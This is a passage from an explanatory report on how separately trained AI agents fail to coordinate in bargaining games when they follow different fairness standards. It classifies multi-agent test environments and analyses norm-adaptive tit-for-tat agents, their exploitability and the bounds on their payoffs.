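Other features of the design made failure more likely. The agents' policies were fixed when they met, so they couldn't learn from repeated failures. They couldn't discuss the problem, and most had no policy designed for dealing with an agent that used a different standard. In the same workshop paper, Stastny and colleagues tested agents that could switch standards, and these did better. The two bargaining games were also built to bring out the problem, so the losses don't indicate how much agents would lose in an ordinary negotiation.

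LOLA may also be a weak test of what training can achieve in complex games. Zhao (2022) reported in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* that LOLA often fails to learn reciprocity when the policies are neural networks. This is partly because two networks that behave identically can lead to different updates. LOLA's weakness on the grid could therefore come from the training method rather than from bargaining. This is less of a concern in the concert game, where each LOLA policy was a short list of probabilities.

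Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2021 study. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test environments, includes a repeated Bach or Stravinsky game in which an agent meets unfamiliar partners, such as one that always insists on Bach and another that takes turns. These tests show whether an agent can adapt to a particular kind of partner, but they don't put two welfare functions in conflict.

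The closest independent evidence comes from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), which tested LOLA in Chicken, another bargaining problem. Against an ordinary learner, LOLA drove straight ahead until the other agent gave way, and scored 0.94. When two LOLA agents met, both drove straight ahead and scored -85.96. This supports the idea that a method known for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can do very badly in a bargaining problem. However, the cause of failure was different from that in the concert game, where the policies were fixed. The LOLA agents were still learning as they played, and each was trying to teach the other to give way.

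## Which test environments fall into each class?

Stastny and colleagues chose or built four environments for their experiments and knew the class of each. Most environments in multi-agent learning have only a loose label, such as "mixed-motive", which covers both the prisoner's dilemma and Bach or Stravinsky. Three questions are enough to classify these environments.

1. **Is there a temptation to defect?** Start from an outcome that is good for everyone. If a player can gain by a change that hurts the others, and all would lose if everyone made it, the environment is a social dilemma.
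2. **Do impartial welfare functions select different, incompatible outcomes?** Two outcomes are incompatible if a player who aims for one and a player who aims for the other both do badly. If so, well-meaning designers can clash, and the environment is an asymmetric bargaining problem.
3. **Does symmetry single out one outcome?** Swap the players' places and see whether the same payoffs are available. If they are, and the players can toss a coin or take turns, there is usually one arrangement that treats them alike. Where the players still have different favourites, this is a symmetric bargaining problem.

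Checking symmetry first saves time, because the same outcome usually maximizes all reasonable welfare functions in a symmetric game. This can also happen in an asymmetric game, such as the concert game with payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11).

The table assumes repeated play, which most of the experiments use. "Not needed" means the players' favourite efficient outcomes do not conflict.

| Environment | Temptation? | Do standards clash? | Does symmetry settle it? | Class |
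|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | yes | no | yes, constant cooperation | social dilemma |
| Stag hunt | no | no | not needed | neither |
| Pure coordination | no | no | not needed | pure coordination |
| Chicken | yes | no | yes | both, symmetric |
| Bach or Stravinsky, symmetric | no | no | yes, coin or turns | symmetric bargaining |
| Bach or Stravinsky, asymmetric | no | yes | no | asymmetric bargaining |
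| Gathering | yes, if apples are scarce | no | yes, equal shares | social dilemma |
| Wolfpack | depends on the rewards | no | yes, hunting together | close to a stag hunt |
| Coin Game | yes | no | yes, own coins only | social dilemma |
| Clean Up | yes | no | yes, shared cleaning | social dilemma |
| Commons Harvest | yes | no | yes, equal restraint | social dilemma |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | yes | yes | no | both, asymmetric |
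| Allelopathic Harvest, equal groups | yes | no | yes, coin or turns | both, symmetric |
| Allelopathic Harvest, unequal groups | yes | yes | no | both, asymmetric |
| Splitting items with private values | no, if deals bind | often | only before the values are drawn | asymmetric bargaining |
| Diplomacy | yes | yes, between allies | no | both, inside a contest |

### Doubtful cases among the matrix games

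The repeated prisoner's dilemma has many efficient equilibria, but the table lists it only as a social dilemma because constant cooperation is best by every reasonable impartial standard.

Chicken is harder to place, because the best even-handed arrangement depends on the payoffs. In the version introduced earlier, two cooperators get -1 each, and players who take turns defecting average -1.5, so constant cooperation is best. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, two "doves" get 3 each, a "hawk" who meets a dove gets 5 and the dove gets 2, and two hawks get nothing. Players who take turns as the hawk average 3.5, which beats playing dove every time. An agent trained on the first version could therefore punish a partner trained on the second for taking its turn as the hawk.

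Symmetry can also determine the payoffs but leave open which moves produce them. In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, taking turns gives each friend an average of 2.5 per round, but if both start with their own favourite and switch every round, they never meet. If one switches every round and the other every three rounds, they meet in either four or two of every six rounds, depending on how they start. Symmetric bargaining problems are easier than asymmetric ones because the players share an idea of fairness, but they are not trivial for separately trained agents, who may still fail to coordinate their moves.

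### Gridworlds built as social dilemmas

In Gathering, two players collect apples that grow back, and each can fire a beam that removes the other for a while. Removing a rival helps a player when apples are scarce, but if both keep shooting, they collect fewer apples. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase one prey. A catch rewards every wolf nearby, and each gets more if both are there. Hunting together is best for both, so the main risk is waiting for a partner who hunts alone.

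Such games have no "cooperate" action, so researchers have to work out what counts as cooperation. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) describes how Joel Leibo and colleagues did this in 2017. They measured how often each trained policy fired its beam, used a threshold to split the policies into aggressive and peaceful, and recorded what each pairing earned. The resulting two-by-two payoff table for the whole gridworld can reveal a temptation to defect. But it has only one row for cooperation, so it can't show whether there are several ways to cooperate that suit different players, and researchers who use only this method will tend to find social dilemmas.

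The Coin Game puts a red and a blue player on a grid where red and blue coins appear. A player gains 1 for taking any coin and loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of the first player's colour. Players average zero if both take every coin they can, and half a point each per coin if both take only their own colour.

That rule is no longer obviously fair if the colours aren't equally common. Suppose three coins in four are red. Under the usual rule, Red then averages 0.75 per coin and Blue 0.25. If Red lets Blue take one in every six red coins, each averages 0.375, but their total falls from 1 to 0.75. The first arrangement scores higher on the utilitarian function and the second on the egalitarian function. A Red player who follows the utilitarian standard would punish Blue for following the egalitarian one. Changing how often each colour appears therefore makes this standard social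 dilemma an asymmetric bargaining problem too.

In Clean Up, apples grow only while somebody keeps a nearby river clean, and cleaning earns no reward. Players can disagree about who should clean, and if a few cleaners are enough, each player would rather leave the job to others. When the players are alike, the natural solution is to take equal turns. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that players strip bare never recovers. Everyone gains if players limit their harvest, and players in equal positions can do so equally.

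These two games would change class if, for example, one player cleaned faster than the rest. The utilitarian function might then be highest when that player cleans all the time, while the egalitarian function would be higher if they cleaned less.

### The asymmetric bargaining Coin Game

Stastny and colleagues built an asymmetric grid game in which a Cooperation coin and a Disagreement coin appear at the same time, each either red or blue. The players can collect the Cooperation coin only by moving onto it at the same moment. Only the player whose colour matches the Disagreement coin can take it, and that player can do so alone.

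Some invented payoffs show how temptation and disagreement combine. Suppose the joint coin gives Red 3 and Blue 1, while a coin that Blue takes alone gives Blue 2 and Red nothing. Always taking the joint coin gives the largest total. If Blue takes the solo coin half the time, both players average 1.5, which is the highest average the worse-off player can get.

The game is a social dilemma because Blue is tempted to leave the joint coin and get 2 instead of 1. But under the egalitarian standard, Blue would be entitled to leave it half the time. Red sees the same move in both cases, so Red has to judge from how often Blue leaves whether Blue is cheating or claiming a fair share. Either player can punish the other by waiting, because it takes both to collect the joint coin. In the worst case, both wait and get nothing.

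### Bach or Stravinsky and Chicken in Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a test suite from the AI company DeepMind, has more than 50 environments and 250 test scenarios. Researchers train a group of agents in an environment and then place some of them among bots they didn't train with. The main score is the average reward of the agents under test, excluding the bots.

The suite turns matrix games into gridworlds. Players collect tokens that stand for moves, and when one zaps another, the two play a round. Each player starts with one token of each kind and chooses a move with probability proportional to the tokens they carry, so a player who collects five Bach tokens plays Bach with probability 6/7. If both players do this, the Bach fan gets about 2.2 and the Stravinsky fan about 1.5, compared with 3 and 2 in the matrix game. If they collect opposite tokens, each gets about 0.6 instead of 0, so failing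 to coordinate is slightly less harmful. A player can also sometimes avoid this failure by watching what the other picks up.

*Melting Pot 2.0* classifies Bach or Stravinsky as asymmetric because the players have fixed roles, one as a Bach fan and the other as a Stravinsky fan. This report treats the game as symmetric because its payoffs, (3, 2) and (2, 3), mirror each other.

In the two-player version, the bots follow simple rules. The payoffs below assume that both players commit fully to a move.

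| Partner | Best response | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Insists on its own favourite | give way | 2 |
| Copies the tested agent's last choice | keep to one's own favourite | 3 |
| Takes turns | take turns in step | 2.5 |

In the eight-player version, agents also have to deal with group conventions. In one scenario, a single tested agent that prefers Bach joins seven bots that always choose Stravinsky. In another, the seven bots switch their choice every two rounds. In others, seven tested agents have to keep their own convention when a bot that doesn't adapt joins them.

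Some of the bots in Chicken punish an agent for playing hawk. One plays dove until the agent plays hawk, then plays hawk forever, so the agent does best by always playing dove with it. Another plays tit-for-tat, and the agent does best by alternating with it. Playing hawk is therefore part of the best strategy with the second bot but triggers permanent punishment from the first, and the agent has to find out which partner it has without setting off that punishment.

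These scenarios test adaptation better than bargaining, because an agent can earn a perfect score by giving way to a stubborn bot. An agent that yields to anyone who insists would do well here, but it would serve its principal badly if other developers learned of the habit. Two agents with perfect scores might also fail when paired with each other, if each tests whether the other will yield. When equal numbers of Bach fans and Stravinsky fans are under test, their average reward is 2.5 whether they always go to Bach or take turns, so the main score doesn't show who had to compromise. *Melting Pot 2.0* suggests measuring the bots' rewards and the inequality among them as secondary scores, which would help.

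The published scores run from 0 for an agent that moves at random to 1 for an "exploiter", an agent trained on the test scenario. *Beyond the high score* (2025) describes the same kind of scale in a contest based on the suite, where entries could score above 1 by beating the best baseline. The scale is misleading in Melting Pot's version of the Coin Game, because random play does so badly that every trained agent seems to do well, although none learned to cooperate.

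Overall, agents trained on the group's reward did worse than selfish ones in *Melting Pot 2.0*. But they did best in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and two versions of Commons Harvest, and they were the only agents that learned to do significantly better than random in Clean Up. In Bach or Stravinsky, tested in the original 2021 suite, they did about as well as selfish agents with their training partners but closer to random with unfamiliar bots, apparently because they had trained only with partners who cooperated.

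Even in the social dilemmas, the agents under test usually come from one training process. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), for example, places five copies of the same agent with two selfish bots in Commons Harvest. The five copies easily agree on a convention because they all learned the same one.

### Allelopathic Harvest

Köster and colleagues designed Allelopathic Harvest to study how conventions form among players with different tastes. Berries of several colours grow in a field, and each colour ripens faster the more of the field it covers. Players can replant unripe berries in another colour, eat ripe ones, or zap each other out of the game for a while. Each player gets a reward of 2 for eating a berry of their favourite colour and 1 for any other.

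The stakes are easy to calculate in the simpler version in *Melting Pot 2.0*, which has 348 plants in three colours, eight players who prefer red and eight who prefer green. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with probability 0.000005 times the number of plants of its colour. Suppose the players eat every berry as it ripens and share the berries equally.

| Field | Red fan, per 1,000 steps | Green fan, per 1,000 steps |
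|---|---|---|
| Equal parts red, green and blue | 17 | 17 |
| Half red, half green, each group eating its favourite | 38 | 38 |
| All red | 76 | 38 |
| All green | 38 | 76 |

All agents gain when the field is a single colour, even those that prefer another colour. Compared with an all-red field, splitting the field between red and green halves what agents that prefer red get and leaves those that prefer green no better off, even though a split looks fair. The efficient way to treat the groups alike is to toss a coin for the colour or grow red in some episodes and green in others.

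Köster and colleagues noted that with two groups and two colours, the game is strategically equivalent to Bach or Stravinsky. This is true of the choice of colour, but the game is also a social dilemma, because planting takes time that a player could spend eating and each would rather leave it to the others.

The utilitarian and egalitarian standards conflict when the groups are unequal in size. With 16 red fans and 8 green fans, if each player eats one berry, an all-red field is worth 40 in total and an all-green field only 32. The utilitarian function therefore always chooses red, while the egalitarian function alternates between the colours, so that everyone averages 1.5 per berry. If green fans valued green berries at more than 3 instead of 2, the utilitarian choice would switch to green. In experiments with groups of this size, Köster and colleagues found that the smaller group could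 shift the field towards its colour, but only when its members' preference was very strong.

The main experiments had 24 players, 685 plants and five colours, and each player learned with its own neural network. The experiments varied the players' tastes and the state of the field at the start of each episode.

| Berries eaten | All players share a favourite | Four equal groups with different favourites |
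|---|---|---|
| Field starts in one colour | most | most |
| Field starts evenly mixed | fewer | fewest |

Different colour preferences did no harm once a convention was in place. Even players who all preferred red left a yellow field alone. When the players still had to choose a colour, groups with different preferences planted over each other's work and zapped each other more.

Free riding caused a separate loss. Even when all 24 players had the same favourite colour, they stopped planting once about 58% of the field was one colour. Beyond that point, a player gained more by eating than by planting.

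Köster and colleagues also made a comparison that the 2021 experiments lack. In one condition, the players liked all colours equally, which made choosing a colour a pure coordination problem. These players settled more firmly on one colour and earned more than the groups with different tastes. This is direct evidence that conflicting preferences make coordination harder for learning agents that train together, but the experiment did not test strangers who meet after training.

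Without a large enough group, no colour spread far and rewards stayed low. A large group made success possible but didn't guarantee it. In a longer run with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents, each group first planted its own colour. Members of the smaller groups then began to plant red, the largest group's favourite, gradually turning the field that colour. Agents can learn to support a convention they don't prefer, but these agents needed long training with the same partners.

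With four equal groups, whichever colour Köster and colleagues made brighter became the convention, probably because of how neural networks of this type add up visual input. Separately trained agents might coordinate by the same accident if they all saw the same picture, but the outcome would not be fair.

One experiment by Köster and colleagues came closer to play between strangers. They trained 12 networks and drew the 24 players from them at random for each episode, so the most popular colour varied. The agents could have adapted by noticing which colour had the most support and joining in, but they didn't learn to do this.

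### Learning norms from punishment

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, tried to help agents settle on a convention by giving them a shared record of who had zapped whom. Each agent trains a classifier on this record to predict which behaviour the group would punish. The agent then gets a small extra reward for zapping players whose behaviour is classified as disapproved, and a penalty twice as large for zapping anyone else.

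Adding the classifier magnifies whatever pattern of punishment first arises by chance. In 20 runs of Allelopathic Harvest with three colours, the most common colour came to cover more than half of the field on average, and the agents earned more than those without the classifier, even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped. The number of zaps hardly changed, so the improvement came from a change in which agents were punished.

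But the method doesn't ensure that players settle on a good convention. Half of the players preferred red and half preferred green, yet some runs settled on blue, which treats the two groups equally but gives neither its favourite.

Vinitsky and colleagues wrote that this game and a second one, Clean Up with a start-up problem, "have the flavor of bargaining problems". The description fits the second game less well. Its river contains two kinds of pollution, and apples grow only if the players clean mostly one kind. The players have no reason to prefer either kind, so choosing one is a pure coordination problem. The conflict is over who cleans, as in ordinary Clean Up.

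In this second game, agents still improved when they learned only from the punishments they saw themselves, but by less. The gains also faded unless the researchers froze the classifier early in training. An agent with a frozen classifier could have trouble cooperating with agents from other groups. If one group had learned to punish anyone who planted green and another to punish anyone who planted red, they would presumably punish each other. Vinitsky and colleagues trained and tested each group separately, so their results don't show what would happen if two groups met.

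### Splitting items

Explicit negotiation tasks are the clearest bargaining problems. In Deal or No Deal, which Mike Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2017, two players divide a few books, hats and balls by chatting in ordinary English. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, but each knows only their own values for the items. Both get nothing if they fail to agree.

Suppose two players must divide one book, two hats and three balls. Player 1 values a book at 1, a hat at 3 and a ball at 1, while Player 2 values them at 4, 0 and 2. The largest total comes from giving Player 1 the hats and Player 2 everything else, for payoffs of (6, 10). Moving one ball to Player 1 gives (7, 8), which has a smaller total but a higher minimum. The first division is best under the utilitarian and Nash functions, and the second is best under the egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions. If Player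 1 insists on the second division and Player 2 on the first, they claim four balls in total, so there is no deal.

Kris Cao and colleagues' 2018 game has the same structure but needs no English. Two trained agents, each with its own hidden values for three types of item, take turns proposing how to divide them and get nothing if neither accepts a proposal before a random time limit. In some versions, they can also send messages that have no fixed meaning. Selfish agents learned to negotiate through proposals but made little use of the messages. Agents that shared their rewards learned to use the messages, but sharing rewards removes the conflict, so their success is weak evidence about bargaining. Stastny and colleagues pointed out that none of these agents had to negotiate with a separately trained one.

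Players in both games have no temptation to break an agreement, because an accepted deal takes effect at once. They can still gain by misstating their values. This makes normative disagreement harder to resolve, since a player can't apply any of the four welfare functions without knowing what the other player would gain.

Before the values are drawn, these games are symmetric except for who moves first. Over thousands of games with new values each time, an arrangement that maximises the total would give both players the highest average, so all four functions would favour it. After the draw, a game may be asymmetric, with one player standing to gain much more than the other. Designers who test agents over many random draws may therefore see less disagreement than a company would in a single large negotiation, or in a long series where it is always the buyer.

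### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven European powers compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 wins. If the score is each player's share of the centres, the scores always add up to the same total. Every outcome is then Pareto-optimal, and the utilitarian function gives them all the same value, so the game as a whole is a contest rather than a bargaining problem.

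In Diplomacy, players bargain within alliances. France and Germany may both gain by attacking England together, but they have to agree on who gets which supply centres, and either can break the alliance later. Because they start from different positions, they can't use symmetry to choose a split. Stastny and colleagues therefore wrote that the game contains "implicit bargaining problems".

In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent entirely through self-play for the version of Diplomacy without messages. Its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human games, which the researchers took as strong evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria. The finding supports the general concern about separate training, but it doesn't show whether the agents disagreed over shares or just followed different conventions, such as how to signal an alliance through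 moves.

### A recent bargaining game without cross-play

Item splitting is still used as a test. In *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Wellman (2026) had two players with private values alternate offers for up to ten rounds. Each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1%, and both players get nothing if they never agree. A player who holds out until the last round therefore loses less than a tenth of the deal's value, as long as the other player gives way in time.

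This is a true bargaining problem, but Nguyen and Wellman scored their solutions by regret, the amount a player could gain by changing only their own strategy. Their method learns from a fixed set of 500 to 2,000 recorded games and tended to find solutions with lower regret than the alternatives. They use "equilibrium selection" to mean choosing the solution most likely to be a real equilibrium, which differs from choosing the one a stranger will play. In the concert game, for example, always meeting at Bach and always meeting at Stravinsky both have zero regret, so regret can't distinguish them.

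The recent tests in Yokai used cross-play, but only for players who share a goal. Nguyen and Wellman's experiment could be extended with little extra work to cover players whose goals differ. They averaged their results over ten trials, and each trial produces its own set of policies, so pairing players from different trials would show how often they reach a deal and which player benefits more.

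## Can an agent accommodate another's norm without being exploited?

Each tit-for-tat agent in the 2021 experiments followed one welfare function and could otherwise only punish. When two agents with different functions met, neither could adopt the other's. Stastny and colleagues therefore built agents that accept several welfare functions and can switch between them. These agents cooperated far more often, but a partner that never switches can take advantage of them.

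### What a norm contains

Social scientists mostly agree that a norm is a rule about acceptable behaviour in a group, together with sanctions for breaking it. In the formal version by Stastny and colleagues, a norm gives each player:

- prescribed policies, which are the ways of playing that comply with the norm
- a detection rule, which judges from everything the player has observed whether someone has deviated
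- punishment policies, which the player uses once the rule detects a deviation.

In repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, one norm is for both friends to go to Bach every round, and for either to keep going if the other doesn't. Another norm is the same but with Stravinsky. Under either norm, a player punishes the other with the same action that complies with the norm. For example, when Player 1 goes to Bach alone, he follows his norm and also denies Player 2 the company she wants.

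More generally, any equilibrium of a repeated game corresponds to a norm, which consists of the expected play and the threats that sustain it. Two people can share a welfare function and still have different norms. In the tariff example, both countries accepted the same treaty but had different detection rules, so they disagreed about whether a new health law broke it.

A norm-adaptive policy has at least two norms and picks one of them according to what has happened so far. The formal definition requires only that the policy choose each norm after at least one possible history. A policy of going to Bach in odd rounds and Stravinsky in even rounds would satisfy this, even though it ignores the other player. Whether adaptiveness helps therefore depends on the rule for switching between norms.

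Players can disagree about that rule too. One agent might expect both sides to draw lots after a clash, while another expects whoever has lost less to give way. Stastny and colleagues call a norm "higher-order" if the policies it prescribes are themselves norm-adaptive.

### Checking for a different norm before punishing

The adaptive version of tit-for-tat takes a set of welfare functions instead of a single one, and works as follows.

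1. The agent picks a function from its set, either at random or in order of preference, and cooperates according to it.
2. If the agent detects that its partner is merely following a different welfare function, it draws again from the set.
3. If the agent detects defection instead, it punishes the partner as before.

The agent checks for a different norm before it punishes, because punishing an honest disagreement loses a lot of payoff. In the earlier example of the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, the joint coin gives Red 3 and Blue 1, and a coin that Blue takes alone gives Blue 2. An egalitarian Blue alternates between the two kinds of coin, so both players average 1.5.

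Suppose Red is utilitarian and treats each solo coin as cheating. Blue gains 1 by taking the coin, so Red has to make Blue lose more than 1. If nobody collects anything while Red waits, Red must wait as long as it takes to collect two coins. Blue's norm still entitles it to the solo coin, so Blue takes it again at the next opportunity. Because the punishment doesn't change Blue's behaviour, it only halves both players' payoffs, to an average of 0.75 each.

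An agent can also make the opposite mistake and excuse too much. A purely selfish Blue could take the solo coin exactly as often as an egalitarian Blue would, and Red could not tell them apart. Even an honest partner can be hard to recognise. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) studied agents that keep learning while they play and punish a partner that departs from an agreed course of learning. Because an agent can't fully observe its partner's policy, it has to infer whether the partner is learning cooperatively. Stastny and colleagues made recognition easier by letting agents know each other's rewards and using only two welfare functions.

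Drawing again at random also matters, because two flexible friends who switched concerts after every clash would keep missing each other. If they draw at random, they have an even chance of meeting each time. Stastny and colleagues describe their algorithm as a more general variant of one that Craig Boutilier proposed in 1999 for pure coordination games, where the players don't care which option they settle on.

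### Gains in the two bargaining games

In the concert game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets of welfare functions did not overlap. Otherwise, their payoffs were close to the best attainable. One flexible agent was enough to coordinate, since it could switch to whichever concert a fixed partner insisted on.

Results in the asymmetric Coin Game were less even. With fixed agents, one pairing of a utilitarian and an inequity-averse agent had scored only 0.12 on the normalised scale. The table shows the results when one or both agents in that pairing accepted either function.

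| Agent in the utilitarian's place | Agent in the inequity-averse agent's place | Score |
|---|---|---|
| utilitarian only | inequity-averse only | 0.12 |
| utilitarian only | accepts either | 0.69 |
| accepts either | inequity-averse only | above 0.9 |
| accepts either | accepts either | above 0.9 |

A score of 0.69 is a large improvement, but two fixed utilitarians scored 0.82. The gap probably arises because the flexible agent sometimes starts with the inequity-averse function and takes a coin alone, and its utilitarian partner punishes it before it switches functions. A flexible agent in the utilitarian's place can recognise why its partner took the coin and choose not to punish it. If this explanation is right, flexibility is most valuable in the agent that would otherwise punish. When the fixed agents' functions were swapped, they already scored about 0.9, so flexibility had little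 room to improve the result.

These scores don't show which agent conceded. A pair can score close to 1 by following either agent's function, so an agent that always concedes looks as successful as one that gets its preferred outcome half the time.

The results also suggest that companies could prevent many failures without agreeing on one idea of fairness, because their agents need only one welfare function that they all accept. In their March 2021 draft, Stastny and colleagues argued that full coordination between principals would probably become impractical as systems grew more complex, and called for methods that require principals to share less information. One such method could be to publish a list of the welfare functions an agent accepts, but competitors would then also be able to see how far they could push the agent.

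### The cost of being flexible

Stastny and colleagues wrote that adding more functions to an agent's set is a weak Pareto improvement, meaning that it leaves neither player worse off. This is true if the partner follows a single function, but not if the partner is flexible, and the method is meant to produce flexible partners. If Player 2 insists on Stravinsky, Player 1 gets 0 by insisting on Bach and about 2 by accepting either. But if Player 2 is flexible, Player 1 gets 4 by insisting and only about 3 by accepting either, as in the announcement game.

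An agent can also be more or less stubborn. Stastny and colleagues suggested that it might draw its preferred function more often than the others. Suppose the friends each draw a concert separately every round until they meet, then keep going to that concert. Their chances of drawing Bach affect how many rounds pass before they meet and which concert they settle on.

| Player 1 draws Bach | Player 2 draws Bach | Average rounds lost | Chance of settling on Bach |
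|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 1 | 90% |
| 90% | 10% | 4.6 | 50% |
| 99% | 1% | 49.5 | 50% |

Player 1 can raise his chance of getting Bach from 50% to 90% against an even-handed Player 2 without losing any extra rounds. If Player 2 responds with an equal bias towards Stravinsky, neither gains an advantage and both lose more rounds. Losing four or five rounds matters little over thousands, but in a one-off negotiation with a single draw, the same biases would cause failure 82% of the time.

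### A limit on what unexploitable agents can achieve

Stastny and colleagues argue in an appendix that no algorithm can avoid this tradeoff. Suppose Player 1 follows norm w, Player 2 follows norm w′, and each norm is an equilibrium when both players follow it. Let V₁(w, w′) be Player 1's payoff in this case, and V₁(w′) his payoff when both players follow w′.

If both players are following w′, Player 1 cannot gain by changing to w on his own. Therefore

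V₁(w, w′) ≤ V₁(w′).

In the same way, if both are following w, Player 2 cannot gain by changing to w′, so

V₂(w, w′) ≤ V₂(w).

Each player thus gets no more from the mixed pairing than from accepting the other's norm. If Player 1 holds out for Bach and Player 2 for Stravinsky, they can average at most 2 and 1 respectively, which they could reach by spending a third of the rounds together at each concert and missing each other in the remaining third. Two flexible agents average about 3 and 1.5, so in this game, agents that hold out and cannot be exploited lose at least a third of what flexible agents would get.

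The limit exists because a better result for a player who insists would reward insistence. Suppose Player 2's policy normally leads to Stravinsky but is so accommodating that a Player 1 who insists on Bach averages more than 2. Player 1 then does better by insisting than by accepting Stravinsky, so the Stravinsky norm is no longer an equilibrium. A company that knows Player 2's policy has a reason to train its own agent to insist. Letting the agents talk doesn't remove the problem, because the two inequalities hold whatever messages they can send.

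The bound that Stastny and colleagues print is stronger. They write that each player gets at most the smaller of their payoffs under the two norms:

Vᵢ(w, w′) ≤ min{Vᵢ(w), Vᵢ(w′)}.

The equilibrium conditions imply this bound if each player holds out for the norm they prefer, because the other player's norm is then the worse of the two for them. But the bound can fail if both players concede. This can happen in the concert game if we change one cell so that the friends get something when each goes to the other's favourite.

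| | Player 2 concedes (Bach) | Player 2 insists (Stravinsky) |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists (Bach)** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 concedes (Stravinsky)** | 2.5, 1.25 | 2, 2 |

This is a version of Chicken. The utilitarian norm is still for both players to go to Bach, and the egalitarian norm is still for both to go to Stravinsky. Both outcomes are equilibria, since Player 1 would not give up 4 for 2.5, and Player 2 would not give up 2 for 1.25. If Player 1 follows the egalitarian norm and Player 2 follows the utilitarian one, each concedes and they get (2.5, 1.25), which exceeds the printed upper bound of (2, 1).

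The example also meets the proof's other condition, that the mixed pairing must be inefficient, because taking turns at the two concerts would give (3, 1.5). The printed inequality is therefore wrong in general. This affects the argument little, because the argument is mainly about agents that hold out for what they prefer, and the bound is correct for them. But two agents following different norms can do better than the bound if each has adopted the norm that favours the other.

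Giving way is still Player 2's best response to a partner who will never change, so "exploited" has a narrow meaning here. Her principal loses from this only if the partner would have yielded to more resistance, or if her reputation for yielding leads other developers to build stubborn agents.

An agent can weaken that incentive by giving way only some of the time. Suppose Player 2 wants both friends to be flexible, which would give Player 1 an average payoff of 3. If he insists on Bach, she can join him in only three quarters of the rounds, chosen at random. He then averages 3, no more than he would get by being flexible. This also lowers her own average to 0.75, from the 1 she would get by always joining him.

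This works only if Player 2 is right about what a fair compromise would be. She also can't tell whether Player 1 insists on Bach as a tactic or out of a sincere belief in maximising the total, because the behaviour is identical in both cases. Any policy that withholds cooperation from the tactician also withholds it from the sincere utilitarian, which is the kind of mistake norm-adaptive agents are supposed to avoid.

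### How two optimal agents can punish each other forever

The bound is an upper limit, and agents that follow different norms can do much worse. Stastny and colleagues prove this for repeated games in which each norm has an optimal deterministic policy and each player's worst enforceable payoff is lower than their payoff under their preferred norm. The worst enforceable payoff is the most a player can get when the other commits to the single action that hurts them most. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, it is 2 per round for Player 1, whose partner would always choose Stravinsky, and 1 for Player 2, whose partner would always choose Bach.

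The proof starts with any two optimal policies and adds a punishment to each. An agent follows its norm until the other departs from it once, then switches forever to the action that hurts the other most. Two agents with the same norm never depart from it, so they never trigger the punishment, and the new policies are still optimal under their welfare functions.

When agents with different norms meet, one eventually violates the other's norm, and the other starts to punish it. The punished agent then gets less than its own norm would give it, so it must also observe a departure from that norm, and it punishes in return. From then on, neither can average more than its worst enforceable payoff. In the concert game, both get less than this limit, because Player 1 goes to Bach and Player 2 to Stravinsky in every round, which gives each of them 0.

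The proposition establishes that some optimal policies behave this way, but it doesn't establish how often training produces them. Still, an agent that punishes permanently and one that forgives can have identical records with their training partners, because neither has had a reason to punish. A developer who tests agents only in self-play could therefore deploy the harsher one without knowing it.

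### Choosing a norm by argument or by trial

Stastny and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm relies on a short list of welfare functions supplied by the designer and a hand-written rule for switching. They suggested training agents to deliberate together about which principles to use, for instance by comparing the axioms behind different bargaining solutions.

In the dispute over machine hours, such agents could discuss whether the cap on Player 2's use should affect the division, and choose between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions on that basis. But Player 1 gets 1.25 more hours under the Kalai-Smorodinsky function, so his agent has a reason to argue for it whatever its merits.

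The discussion could then become another negotiation over shares. Deliberation seems most promising when the principals sincerely want a fair outcome but are unsure what it is, or when they agree on principles before they know which side those principles will favour. Even then, the agents might disagree about facts. Stastny and colleagues list disagreements over beliefs and models of the world as a separate problem, which choosing a welfare function would not resolve.

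*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a preference ordering records what someone ranks higher but not why. Suppose one group favours free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another favours limits on harmful speech because they protect human dignity. A system that stores only the two rankings treats the disagreement as a difference in taste. The paper proposes that systems also represent the reasons behind norms, so that people and machines can debate and refine those reasons.

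The adaptive tit-for-tat agent has the limitation that Edelman and colleagues describe. It can recognise that its partner follows another welfare function, but it does not know the partner's reasons and can only draw again from its list. Still, knowing the reasons would not stop a principal from insisting on the norm that benefits them most. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

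An agent can instead learn from results which welfare function to use against an unknown opponent. *The Danger Of Arrogance* (2024) introduces Welfare Function Search, which treats this choice as a bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and has to balance trying new options against using ones that have worked. The method uses posterior sampling, in which the learner keeps a probability distribution over how good each option is, draws one value from each distribution, and picks the option with the highest draw. The learner therefore tries uncertain options often at first and poor ones less and less.

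Unlike drawing from a list at random, this method doesn't require the agent to work out which norm its partner follows. If Player 1's partner always went to Stravinsky, he would get 0 with the utilitarian function and 2 with the egalitarian one, so he would settle on the egalitarian one. According to *The Danger Of Arrogance*, the method improved outcomes when agents that try to shape each other's learning played each other, and it preserved their performance against ordinary learners.

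Neither test pairs agents whose developers prefer different norms and chose their methods separately. The method also needs repeated attempts against the same opponent, which a single negotiation doesn't allow. Because the learner yields to any opponent that never yields, a developer who expects to meet it still has a reason to deploy an agent that insists on its preferred norm.

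## Have newer training methods solved bargaining problems?

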